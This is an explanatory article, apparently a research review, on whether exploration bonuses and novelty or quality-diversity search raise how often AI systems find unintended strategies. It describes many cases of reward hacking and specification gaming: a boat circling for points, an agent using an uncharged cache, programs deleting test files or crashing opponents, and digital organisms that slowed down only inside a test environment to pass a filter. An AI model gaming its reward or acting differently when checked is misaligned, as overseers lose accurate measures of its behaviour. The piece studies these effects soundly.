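# Do exploration bonuses and open-ended search make AI systems find more unintended strategies?

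## What are exploration bonuses, open-ended search and unmeasured resources?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated house or a computer with tools, and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it did. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. One complete attempt at a task during training is called a rollout, and training may involve millions of them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

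Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates, such as robot bodies, circuit layouts or pieces of code. Each round makes altered copies of the candidates (variation), runs each copy and gives it a number (scoring), and keeps the high scorers as parents for the next round (selection). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers in the field, describes evolution as an algorithmic process that does not depend on the material it runs in, so it works in software as well as in organisms.

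Both methods select behaviour by its score, which usually doesn't show how the agent or candidate achieved it. Training therefore tends to favour any easier way to a high score than the one the designer intended. But some attempt has to find it first, and exploration affects whether that happens.

### Why rare reward calls for exploration

Neither policy updates nor selection can reinforce an attempt that never happened. When rewards are frequent, small random changes in behaviour are enough, because some do slightly better than others and training can build on the difference. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that this tends to fail when rewards are sparse. Its main test case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. In such games, learning algorithms often fail to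 find a single positive reward. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row with four options each time, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so neither method has a basis for favouring one attempt over another.

One remedy is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying unfamiliar actions or reaching unfamiliar states. It is added to the task reward, the score the system receives in training for doing the task.

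Open-ended search, a more radical remedy from evolutionary computation, keeps producing different solutions instead of converging on one best solution. Novelty search, its purest form, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, whatever their score on the task. In a search for walking robots, it would keep one that hops sideways because no earlier robot did so, even if it never moves forward. Quality-diversity search also uses the score, keeping an archive of the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The best hopper, the best crawler and the best one-legged walker then all stay available as parents for new candidates.

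### The reward and what it leaves out

With a bonus and a charge for resources, the rewarded total for one rollout is:

total reward = task reward + β × exploration bonus − Σ (price × measured cost)

The first half of the formula is standard. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) gives it as r = e + β·i, where e is the reward from the environment, i is the exploration bonus and β sets the bonus's weight. The second half measures the agent's resource use and penalizes the agent for it. Σ adds up the penalties for all the measured resources.

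Suppose an agent has to build a program that passes its tests. Passing gives a task reward of 1, and each second of processor time subtracts 0.01. The machine also has a shared cache of results from earlier jobs, and nothing measures reads from it. Computing everything from scratch takes 40 seconds of processor time, while fetching finished pieces from the cache takes 2. Let β be 0.1 and let the bonus for reading the cache be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has read it, including the current read.

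| Rollout | Task reward | β × bonus | Charge for processor time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute everything (a familiar route) | 1.00 | about 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| First read of the cache | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Hundredth read of the cache | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The cache is an unmeasured resource, meaning something useful that the agent can use without that use being recorded and charged. By the hundredth read the bonus has almost gone, but the cache route still beats the honest computation by 0.39, nearly all of it because cache reads aren't charged. In this example, the bonus can help with discovery, the agent's first successful use of a strategy, but it is hardly needed for retention, in which training makes the strategy frequent afterwards.

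Reading the cache is an unintended strategy, meaning a way of scoring well that the designer did not foresee. Such strategies can be harmful, harmless or useful. An operator might be happy that the agent reuses old work, but would be less pleased if the agent crowded other users' data out of the cache, or if the cache held the answer that the agent was supposed to work out.

In a small enough world, a cost can cover every unintended way of earning reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells in which a robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it from a sensor. The training reward subtracted a fixed multiple of a cost, which covered putting a rug over dirt and picking dirt up without delivering it. Osei proved that in this world the sensor's gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the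 cost, so the cost captures any gain that doesn't come from delivering dirt. The agent trained with the cost stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, while an agent trained without it delivered none. The first agent also trained for longer and saw demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cost alone. The proof depends on a complete list of ways to fool the sensor, which a designer can write for 25 cells and six actions but which is hard to imagine for an agent on a real computer.

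### The main kinds of bonus

The simplest exploration bonuses use visit counts. The bonus shrinks with the number of times n that the agent has been in a state or taken an action there, usually as 1/√n. *#Exploration* (2016) traces this form to older methods with theoretical guarantees. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) describes a stricter version that gives a bonus of 1 for the first visit and nothing after it. Since video-game screens rarely repeat exactly, practical systems often use pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a screen is from how much a statistical model of past screens changes when it is updated on the new one.

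With a prediction-error bonus, a model predicts the result of the agent's action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. The error is small in familiar situations and large in new ones, but it also stays large when results are purely random, which leads to the noisy-TV trap.

Random network distillation, a method from Burda and colleagues, instead bases the bonus on an artificial prediction problem. One neural network has random, frozen weights. A second network learns to copy its outputs on the agent's past observations, and the bonus is the remaining difference between the two networks' outputs. Agents trained with this bonus and no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

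Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. It is defined as H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes entropy bonuses as a standard exploration mechanism in both deep reinforcement learning and language model training. Unlike the other bonuses, an entropy bonus rewards varied choices even when every choice leads somewhere familiar.

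All of these are stand-ins for exploration, and a high bonus does not guarantee that the agent learns much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a world with an alarm that may never ring. At the start, the agent makes one permanent choice. It can inspect the alarm, which reveals whether it will ever ring but leaves a display switched off afterwards, or it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count bonus skips the inspection. Policies that maximise a bonus for surprising observations also skip it. The theorem covers only ideal maximisers, so it does not show how an agent would behave while it is still learning.

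In the cache example, a bonus can draw an agent towards the cache only if reading the cache is new by that bonus's measure. A bonus based on counts of screen images, for instance, would miss a read that leaves the screen unchanged.

### An exploit, and how it stays

An exploit is an unintended strategy that scores well by using a flaw in the reward or the environment and defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and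 went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

The agent retained the circling strategy because circling earned more reward than racing. DeepMind (2020) explains this in terms of reward shaping, the practice of giving some reward on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the added reward is a difference in value between the state the agent enters and the one it leaves. Here, the points for targets made circling a better policy than racing.

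An exploration bonus is also an extra reward along the way, so it could do the same. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, note that neither of the two bonuses they tested has the safe form. A bonus that never fades could sustain a strategy that would otherwise disappear under the task reward and the charges. The cache arithmetic covers only the case where the bonus fades.

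How the boat first came upon the lagoon is less clear. OpenAI's account mentions no exploration bonus and compares no two levels of exploration.

### Comparing rollouts in language models

Much recent work on language-model agents uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average reward more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

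The size of the push is the rollout's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16. If one rollout in 16 earns 1 and the others earn 0, the success gets a push of nearly +4 and each failure gets about −0.25. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a strategy the first time it appears, whether or not the designer would approve of it. If all 16 rollouts score the same, every push is zero. *D-CORE* (2026) reports many such groups in training on tool use, where a model already earned the maximum reward on every attempt, and adds an entropy term to restore some signal.

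GRPO also tends to narrow the range of responses a model tries. As high-reward responses become more probable, entropy falls and responses often become less diverse. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) calls this entropy collapse. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO can make a model less likely to find a correct answer through repeated sampling, even while its accuracy on a single attempt improves.

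This is the main reason for adding bonuses to such training, and the bonuses can be quite simple. In one experiment in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a rollout earned an extra 0.1 if no other rollout in the batch retrieved the same set of paragraphs.

### What "amplifier" has to mean

The claim that exploration bonuses amplify unintended strategies is vague unless it specifies a comparison. A testable version is that, with the same task and the same number of rollouts, the bonus raises the rate of discovery or the rate of retention. The discovery rate is the share of training runs in which the strategy succeeds at least once. The retention rate is the share of those runs in which the strategy is frequent at the end, by a threshold fixed beforehand. If 5 runs in 100 find the cache without a bonus and 15 in 100 find it with one, the bonus has amplified discovery,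 even if the strategy later disappears in all of them.

The equal number of rollouts matters because extra attempts alone make a rare find more likely. Ali Taïga and colleagues complain that papers on exploration often introduce a new bonus together with longer training, a different network or new settings, which obscures the bonus's effect. They trained one type of agent for 200 million frames on each game and varied only the exploration method. The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, the game used to tune them. On the other hard games they showed no visible advantage over occasional random actions, and on easier games they generally lowered scores. The study measured game scores, so it provides no direct evidence about exploits, but its design is the right one to copy.

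In a comparison of this kind by Malegaonkar and colleagues, an agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error. In one version, each step off the path subtracted 1/128 of the reward for success, which was too little to change the best policy. Without a bonus, all six network designs ended at zero success over ten runs each. With either of two exploration bonuses, the five designs with memory succeeded in 13 to 59 percent of evaluation episodes after the same 20 million steps. A small penalty can evidently stop an agent from exploring, and a bonus can undo that. However, when the agent was already rewarded for each step of progress along the path, one of the bonuses lowered success in four of those five designs. These results measure how often agents reached the intended solution, so they may not carry over to unintended ones.

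Exploration might even reduce unintended strategies. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent that was supposed to improve search queries got stuck returning them unchanged, because a loophole in the reward favoured doing so. *SAGE* fixed this by encouraging exploration, with a penalty for copying and a prompt that encouraged alternatives. The definition also leaves open whether a bonus favours unintended strategies in particular. A bonus that tripled the discovery of both intended and unintended solutions would still count as an amplifier of both.

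Stories of surprising finds cannot settle any of this. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 such stories, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved, which is good evidence that unexpected strategies turn up across many kinds of AI system. But because the stories were chosen for being surprising, the collection doesn't count the runs in which nothing odd happened. Attributing a find to an exploration bonus requires comparing runs that have the bonus with matching runs that don't.

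## What have evolution and novelty search found that their designers did not intend?

Ordinary evolutionary search has produced some of the best-known exploits in the field without an exploration bonus. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes many of them. Any increase in exploits from rewarding novelty would therefore add to a baseline rate that is already above zero.

### What selection found without a bonus

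In 1994 Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. When he bred them to swim, some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The flaw was in the physics simulator, which used the Euler method to calculate each part's next position. This method assumes that a part's speed and the forces on it stay constant for a short time step. The resulting error is negligible for ordinary movements but builds up for fast ones.

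A weight on a spring shows how such an error can create energy. Let x be the weight's displacement, v its velocity, ω its rate of oscillation and h the time step. One Euler step gives:

x′ = x + h·v

v′ = v − h·ω²·x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Substituting the new values gives E′ = E(1 + h²ω²), so the simulated spring gains a little energy at every step, whereas a real frictionless spring would gain none. If hω is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 1 percent at each step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps.

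Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the same dependence on speed would explain the twitching. It would also have made the exploit easy to evolve, since each slightly faster twitch would give a creature a little more free energy and make it swim slightly faster. Sims patched the simulator to remove this exploit and a collision bug that threw creatures into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together. Later creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

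Sometimes the flaw was in the opponents. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network evolved to win. Its output units used an exponential function so that it could name squares over a very wide range. With eˣ, for instance, a signal of 5 would mean a square 148 places away, and a signal of 20 would mean one about 485 million places away. A fairly small change in the network could therefore produce an extremely distant move.

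When a network played a distant square, the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Selection counted the forfeit as a win for the network, so networks that opened with a distant move did well. The collection doesn't report a fix. Limiting the size of the board or replaying any match that ended in a crash would have worked.

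Charles Ofria ran into trouble with a filter he had added to limit evolution in his digital organisms. These were self-copying programs with no target to reach, and the fastest copiers came to dominate the population. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they became robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to hold copying speed constant. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

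Copying speeds stayed level at first, then rose. The test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. They registered as slow, passed the test, and copied quickly once they were back in the population. The filter helped them by removing fast mutants that lacked this response.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the rise but did not stop it, because some organisms began performing the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the population itself and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

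### A rare bug worth a million points

A team at the University of Freiburg found the exploits in the Atari game Q*bert using an evolution strategy. This method adds random noise to a neural network's weights, plays the game with each altered copy, and combines the best copies into the next network. The objective was the game's own score.

One exploit used a known bug. The agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and scored points for the kill without losing a life. It could repeat this until the game reached its limit of 100,000 frames. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the other bug. If the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game failed to move on to the next. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept scoring, which raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million.

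This second exploit was unreliable. In *Back to Basics* (2018), the original study, the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games because it could not always trigger the bug. Its scores averaged 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, roughly what you would expect from eight scores near a million and 22 low ones. An exploit that works about a quarter of the time can therefore have a higher average score than a reliable strategy that uses no bug, and selection by average score would keep it.

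*Back to Basics* also gives a rough idea of how often the bug turned up. After five hours of training, its evolution strategy had three results on Q*bert, with averages of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. The team's reimplementation of a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI reached about 12,800, 5,100 and 4,300 in the same time. If each figure comes from a separate training run, as seems likely, the bug turned up in one of three runs with the first method and in none of the three with OpenAI's. That is too few runs to compare the methods, but it suggests that finding the bug depended partly on luck. The collection reports no repair for either bug.

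The swimmers and the Q*bert agent probably reached their exploits in different ways. Faster twitching brought steadily better scores, so selection could improve on it from the start. The Q*bert agent got no extra points from the blinking platforms until it had completed the right sequence. Search that rewards unfamiliar behaviour can help more in a case like Q*bert, where the score doesn't rise as the agent gets closer to the exploit.

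Evolution is also more likely to find a strategy that can be reached in many ways. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting the smooth steering that a well-known textbook design produces. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning, which was an unintended strategy but not an exploit. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible connection weights produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance that the textbook design needed. Random variation was therefore much more likely to find spinning, which also coped better with differences between robots.

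### When a charge or a repair leaves a gap

In one story from the collection, researchers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. They limited processor use to avoid runaway computation, but the limit did not cover time spent waiting. Ordinary selection was enough to produce programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

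In another GenProg experiment, candidates scored well if their output matched the contents of some target files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and without them the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers, including programs that had done nothing unusual. Researchers dealt with these cases by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour, and GenProg then produced working repairs.

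Changing the score to close one loophole could also create another. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall, motionless towers. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some new creatures then scored nearly ten times as well. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled over, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

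This sequence came from plain selection on a flawed score. If Krcah had used a novelty method, the same sequence might have looked like evidence that novelty leads to exploits.

### How novelty search works

Kenneth Stanley got the idea for novelty search from an image he had not been trying to make. He was using Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing which ones to breed from. While working from a picture of an alien face, he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car, and he soon had a recognisable car. He and Joel Lehman then turned the idea of searching without an objective into an algorithm.

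The researcher first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it might be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The algorithm then compares this description with those of other candidates, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. A candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

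novelty(b) = (1/k) × Σ distance(b, bᵢ), for the k closest behaviours bᵢ

With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2, the average of those distances. One that stops 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from its neighbours has a novelty of 0.2. The most novel robots become parents, however far they are from the exit.

Sufficiently novel behaviours also enter the archive. Without it, the population could drift back and forth between corners of the maze, because each corner would count as new again once all the robots had left it. The archive keeps a record of earlier behaviours, so the reward shifts to places that no robot has reached.

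In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with objective-based search in deceptive mazes, where moving closer to the goal leads into dead ends. Objective-based search scored each simulated robot by how close it finished to the goal. Novelty search scored it by how much its final position differed from those of other robots. In the harder of the two mazes, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for objective-based search. Selecting parents at random succeeded in 4 of 40, so selecting them by distance to the goal worked no better than chance.

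A robot in a dead end must first move away from the goal to get out. Selection by distance to the goal penalises that move, but selection for novelty rewards it once the dead end is crowded. Score-based evolution can also sometimes get through steps that lower the score. When Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to compare two numbers, some successful lineages included mutations that halved fitness.

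The maze experiment is a proper comparison of different selection rules on the same task, and the effect is very large. However, it measured whether the search found an intended solution, so it supports a claim about exploits only indirectly. If reaching an exploit also requires going through a stretch of poor scores, novelty search should be better at getting through it.

Whether novelty search favours an unintended strategy depends heavily on the behaviour description. If a bug let the maze robot pass through a wall, the robot would finish somewhere new and become a parent at once, even if it had moved further from the goal. In the tic-tac-toe tournament, a description that recorded only who won would treat a crashed opponent and an ordinary victory as the same behaviour, so novelty search would not favour the crash. A description that included the distance of each move would favour networks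 that made moves further and further away.

### MAP-Elites and the robot that walked on its elbows

MAP-Elites is a widely used form of quality-diversity search. The researcher chooses several measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Pick a stored solution and make an altered copy.
2. Run the copy, and record both its score and its behaviour.
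3. Find the cell that matches the behaviour.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the solution already there.

A slow crawler and a fast runner don't compete if they fall in different cells, whereas in ordinary evolution the runner's descendants would soon crowd out the crawler.

Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) used MAP-Elites to build a large stock of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could quickly find one that still worked if a leg or motor broke. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and scored it by walking speed. Dividing each fraction into five levels, for example, gives a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

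One cell was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure only the settled gait, so any foot contact before the flip did not count.

The designers had not foreseen elbow-walking, but a robot with damaged feet might need such a gait, so it was a useful unintended strategy rather than an exploit. The diversity pressure clearly contributed, because the grid included a cell for zero foot contact, and any gait that landed there would stay until a faster one replaced it. A search for speed alone would probably have discarded elbow-walking as soon as it found a quicker gait. The archive therefore better explains why the search kept elbow-walking than why it found it, since there is no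 matched run without the archive to show whether the search would have found it anyway.

### The humanoid that glided on its hips

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine et al., 2023) applied the same idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its method, PPGA, uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. For a simulated humanoid, the archive's two measures were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground. The task reward favoured moving forward and staying stable, and penalised energy use.

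PPGA starts each round from one policy. It uses PPO to estimate how to change that policy so as to raise the task reward, the contact time of the left foot or that of the right foot. It then combines these changes in various proportions to make a batch of new policies, and it ranks each by how much it improves the archive:

improvement = score of the new policy − score of the policy already in that cell

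For an empty cell, the search measures improvement from a fixed minimum score. If that minimum is 0, a clumsy new gait that scores 2,000 in an empty cell counts as an improvement of 2,000, while a runner that raises the record in an occupied cell from 9,000 to 9,200 counts for only 200. The search ranks these improvements to decide where to move next, so it tends to move toward gaits that the archive lacks.

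According to its method paper, PPGA builds directly on a quality-diversity algorithm called CMA-MAEGA and uses the task reward in both its training and its archive. The humanoid result is therefore evidence about quality-diversity search, and only loosely about novelty search. Dharna and colleagues, however, describe PPGA as based on novelty search and as not rewarding the agent for solving the task.

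Walking benchmarks of this kind usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would be penalized for the thrashing, and the training algorithm would count some of those penalties against the earlier good steps. But the rule also ends any attempt to move with the torso below that height before it can earn much reward.

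Batra and colleagues wondered what PPGA would find without the rule. They had assumed that near-zero foot contact was impossible. Without it, they told Dharna and colleagues, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot almost never touched the ground.

Two things could have produced the gliding, the diversity search and the missing rule, and a full test would need four kinds of run:

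| | Rule in force | Rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | The fall ends the episode | No run reported |
| PPGA | The fall ends the episode | Hip-gliding |

Sustained gliding required removing the rule that ended an attempt when the humanoid fell, because gliding begins with a fall. Without a run of plain PPO with the rule removed, it is unclear whether the diversity search was also necessary. An untrained humanoid falls over anyway, and without the rule it can still earn reward by moving forward on the floor, so plain PPO might well have found gliding or something like it.

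A comparison by Batra and colleagues gives some evidence on the other side. They ran PPGA and plain PPO on the humanoid task and stored the policies that PPO passed through during training. The best scores were almost the same (9,677 for PPGA and 9,651 for PPO), but PPGA filled 98.67 percent of the archive and PPO only 0.08 percent. A version of PPGA without the foot-contact measures filled 32.06 percent. The PPO figure can't be exact, because the archive had 100 cells and one filled cell would be 1 percent. Even if the true value were 8 percent, the gap would be very wide.

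The diversity search greatly increased the range of gaits in the archive without lowering the best score. This makes it more likely that PPGA would reach near-zero foot contact and keep the gaits it found there, even if gliding was slower than running. It is weaker evidence of how likely plain PPO would be to glide without the rule. On the available evidence, the missing rule made gliding possible, and the diversity search almost certainly helped PPGA retain gliding gaits and may have helped it find them.

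### Why the stories give no rates

The collections leave out uneventful runs, so they can't show how often any method finds exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gathered anecdotes about surprising runs through mailing lists and selected 32 of the 90 submissions for what it called a "greatest hits" collection.

The number of stories about a method's exploits mostly reflects how many people use the method. Suppose 20 of 2,000 projects using ordinary evolution found an exploit, as did 3 of 100 projects using novelty search. Ordinary evolution would supply nearly seven times as many stories, even though its rate was 1 percent and novelty search's was 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and others could just as easily give ordinary evolution the higher rate.

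Researchers' expectations and selective reporting also distort the record. Researchers who use diversity search are looking for unusual behaviour, so they may inspect their results more closely and notice more oddities. But they may also find these oddities less surprising and be less inclined to report them. Papers on all methods tend to describe the final, successful experiments and leave out runs that exploited a bug. The collection recommends surveying researchers on how often they meet such surprises, though the answers would still be self-reported.

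Rates exist for outcomes that researchers set out to measure. Lenski's team ran replicate populations and found that the ability to compare two numbers evolved in about half of them. Lehman and Stanley reported success in 39 of 40 runs because their experiment tested whether the search reached the goal. Exploits usually turned up during other work. Researchers fixed them and had little reason to rerun the flawed version to measure how often the exploit came back.

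### Similar finds from different methods

Dharna and colleagues respond to the worry about selection by comparing the hip-gliding humanoid with the elbow-walking robot. They argue that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely discover similar exploits. If very different methods keep finding the same kinds of exploits, the stories can't all be flukes of one method, and the cause probably lies in the scoring and the environment.

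That conclusion is plausible, but the two robots they chose are weak evidence for it. Both came from quality-diversity searches whose archives were organised by how often the feet touched the ground. Each archive therefore had a place for a gait with no foot contact, which may be why the results look so alike. The comparison is at least as strong evidence that the archive matters as it is that the method does not.

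Many kinds of search seem able to exploit a simulator that handles collisions badly. Sims's jumping creatures exploited faulty collision code under ordinary selection. Decades later, agents trained by reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek exploited the contact physics of a different simulator. The hiders pushed ramps into the corner of the play area at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Neither account attributes the exploit to a reward for novelty.

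Two experiments with disabled robot arms are an even closer match. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm to a target in mid-air when a bug disabled the arm's main motor. Ordinary evolution still found a solution. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target, then whipped it back so that inertia swung the whole robot round. Years later, Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible, and in a follow-up experiment they disabled the gripper so that it could not open. The search found ways of hitting the box that forced the fingers apart and left the box firmly in their grip.

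In both experiments, the search recovered an ability that the robot was supposed to lack, but only the newer search rewarded variety. The older search took five times as long as it had with a working motor. Rewarding variety might have helped it find the whipping movement sooner, or it might have led it to spend the time trying other elbow movements. Comparing the two experiments can't settle this, because they used different arms, tasks and flaws.

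## When does the bonus itself become the thing the agent exploits?

The exploits described so far raised the task score. An exploration bonus is a second source of reward, which an agent can exploit by repeating something that keeps earning the bonus without helping with the task. This can happen whenever the bonus keeps rewarding an experience after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. The best-known case is the noisy-TV trap, in which an agent keeps watching a source of randomness because each observation looks new.

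### Why randomness keeps earning reward

Another name for a prediction-error bonus is curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as the surprise of the outcome:

bonus = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

Here p is the probability that the agent's predictive model assigned to what happened. In a predictable corridor, p rises towards 1 as the model learns, and the bonus falls towards zero.

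Now suppose the agent can press a button that switches a television to one of 16 channels at random. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press earns a bonus of 4 (using base-2 logarithms), no matter how often the agent has pressed the button. The average surprise under a perfect model is the entropy of the outcome, so an agent that maximises this bonus will seek out the most random events.

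In their experiments, Burda and colleagues used the squared difference between prediction and outcome, which has the same weakness. If a light comes on half the time, and the model codes "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time.

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) split prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is randomness in the environment, which no amount of data can remove. Bias is systematic error in the model, perhaps because the model is too simple. Variance comes from having seen too few examples, and it shrinks with experience. A good explorer should look for variance, but the agent observes only the total error.

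Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can produce the same kind of error as true randomness. For example, a screen of encrypted text would follow a fixed rule, but a small network would probably never learn it.

How strongly the trap attracts an agent depends on the weight β. If reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and β is 0.01, the flickering light adds 0.0025 per step. If delayed rewards aren't discounted, watching it for 400 steps gives as much reward as reaching the goal once. Until the agent first reaches the goal, that small bonus may be the only reward it receives.

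### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues first trained agents with prediction error as their only reward, in 54 environments that included 48 Atari games. These agents outscored random play in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on the version of the bonus. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Running out of lives restores the full wall, which the model already predicts well, so the agent tries to stay alive. Seeking surprise often led to good play, and the team did not observe the noisy-TV trap in any of the games.

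Researchers tested whether an agent would exploit the bonus itself in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents without an exploration bonus never reached the goal in any trial. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

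They tested two versions of the bonus, which differed in the features (the numbers summarising each image) that the model had to predict. Random features came from a network with frozen random weights. Inverse-dynamics features came from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. This network should learn to ignore things that the agent can't affect.

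Without the television, agents with either version typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding the television drastically slowed learning for both, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. Inverse-dynamics features did not prevent the slowdown, probably because the agent controlled the channel. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so a network trained to identify actions has to encode changes on the screen.

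This is strong evidence that the television caused the slowdown, because the maze, the task reward and the bonus stayed the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because the team reported it as learning curves, which in this study usually averaged only three runs.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

An agent fell into the same trap by accident in Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which tens of thousands of actions can pass between significant rewards. Dharna and colleagues include a first-hand account from the agent's developer, Whidden, who at first rewarded the agent for reaching new screens. The system stored shrunken screen images and compared each screen the agent reached with them. If none matched within a set threshold, the agent earned a reward and the system stored the new screen.

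At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the starting town, with animated water, flowers and walking characters. Each moving element had only a few possible states, but together they could produce a huge number of screens. Six elements with ten states each would give a million combinations. Collecting these screens was much easier than walking to the next town.

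Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer made a screen different enough to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. This is one developer's account of one project, but the change in behaviour is good evidence that the bonus had kept the agent there.

Bonuses that don't use prediction error can create the same trap. Whidden's bonus only checked whether a screen resembled an earlier one. A threshold high enough to filter out moving flowers could also filter out a small but important change, such as a new item in a menu.

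Dharna and colleagues argue that the trap needed a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would not have had this problem. They warn, however, that an agent with more abstract observations might just find other ways to trigger novelty at that higher level.

### Random network distillation in a noisy room

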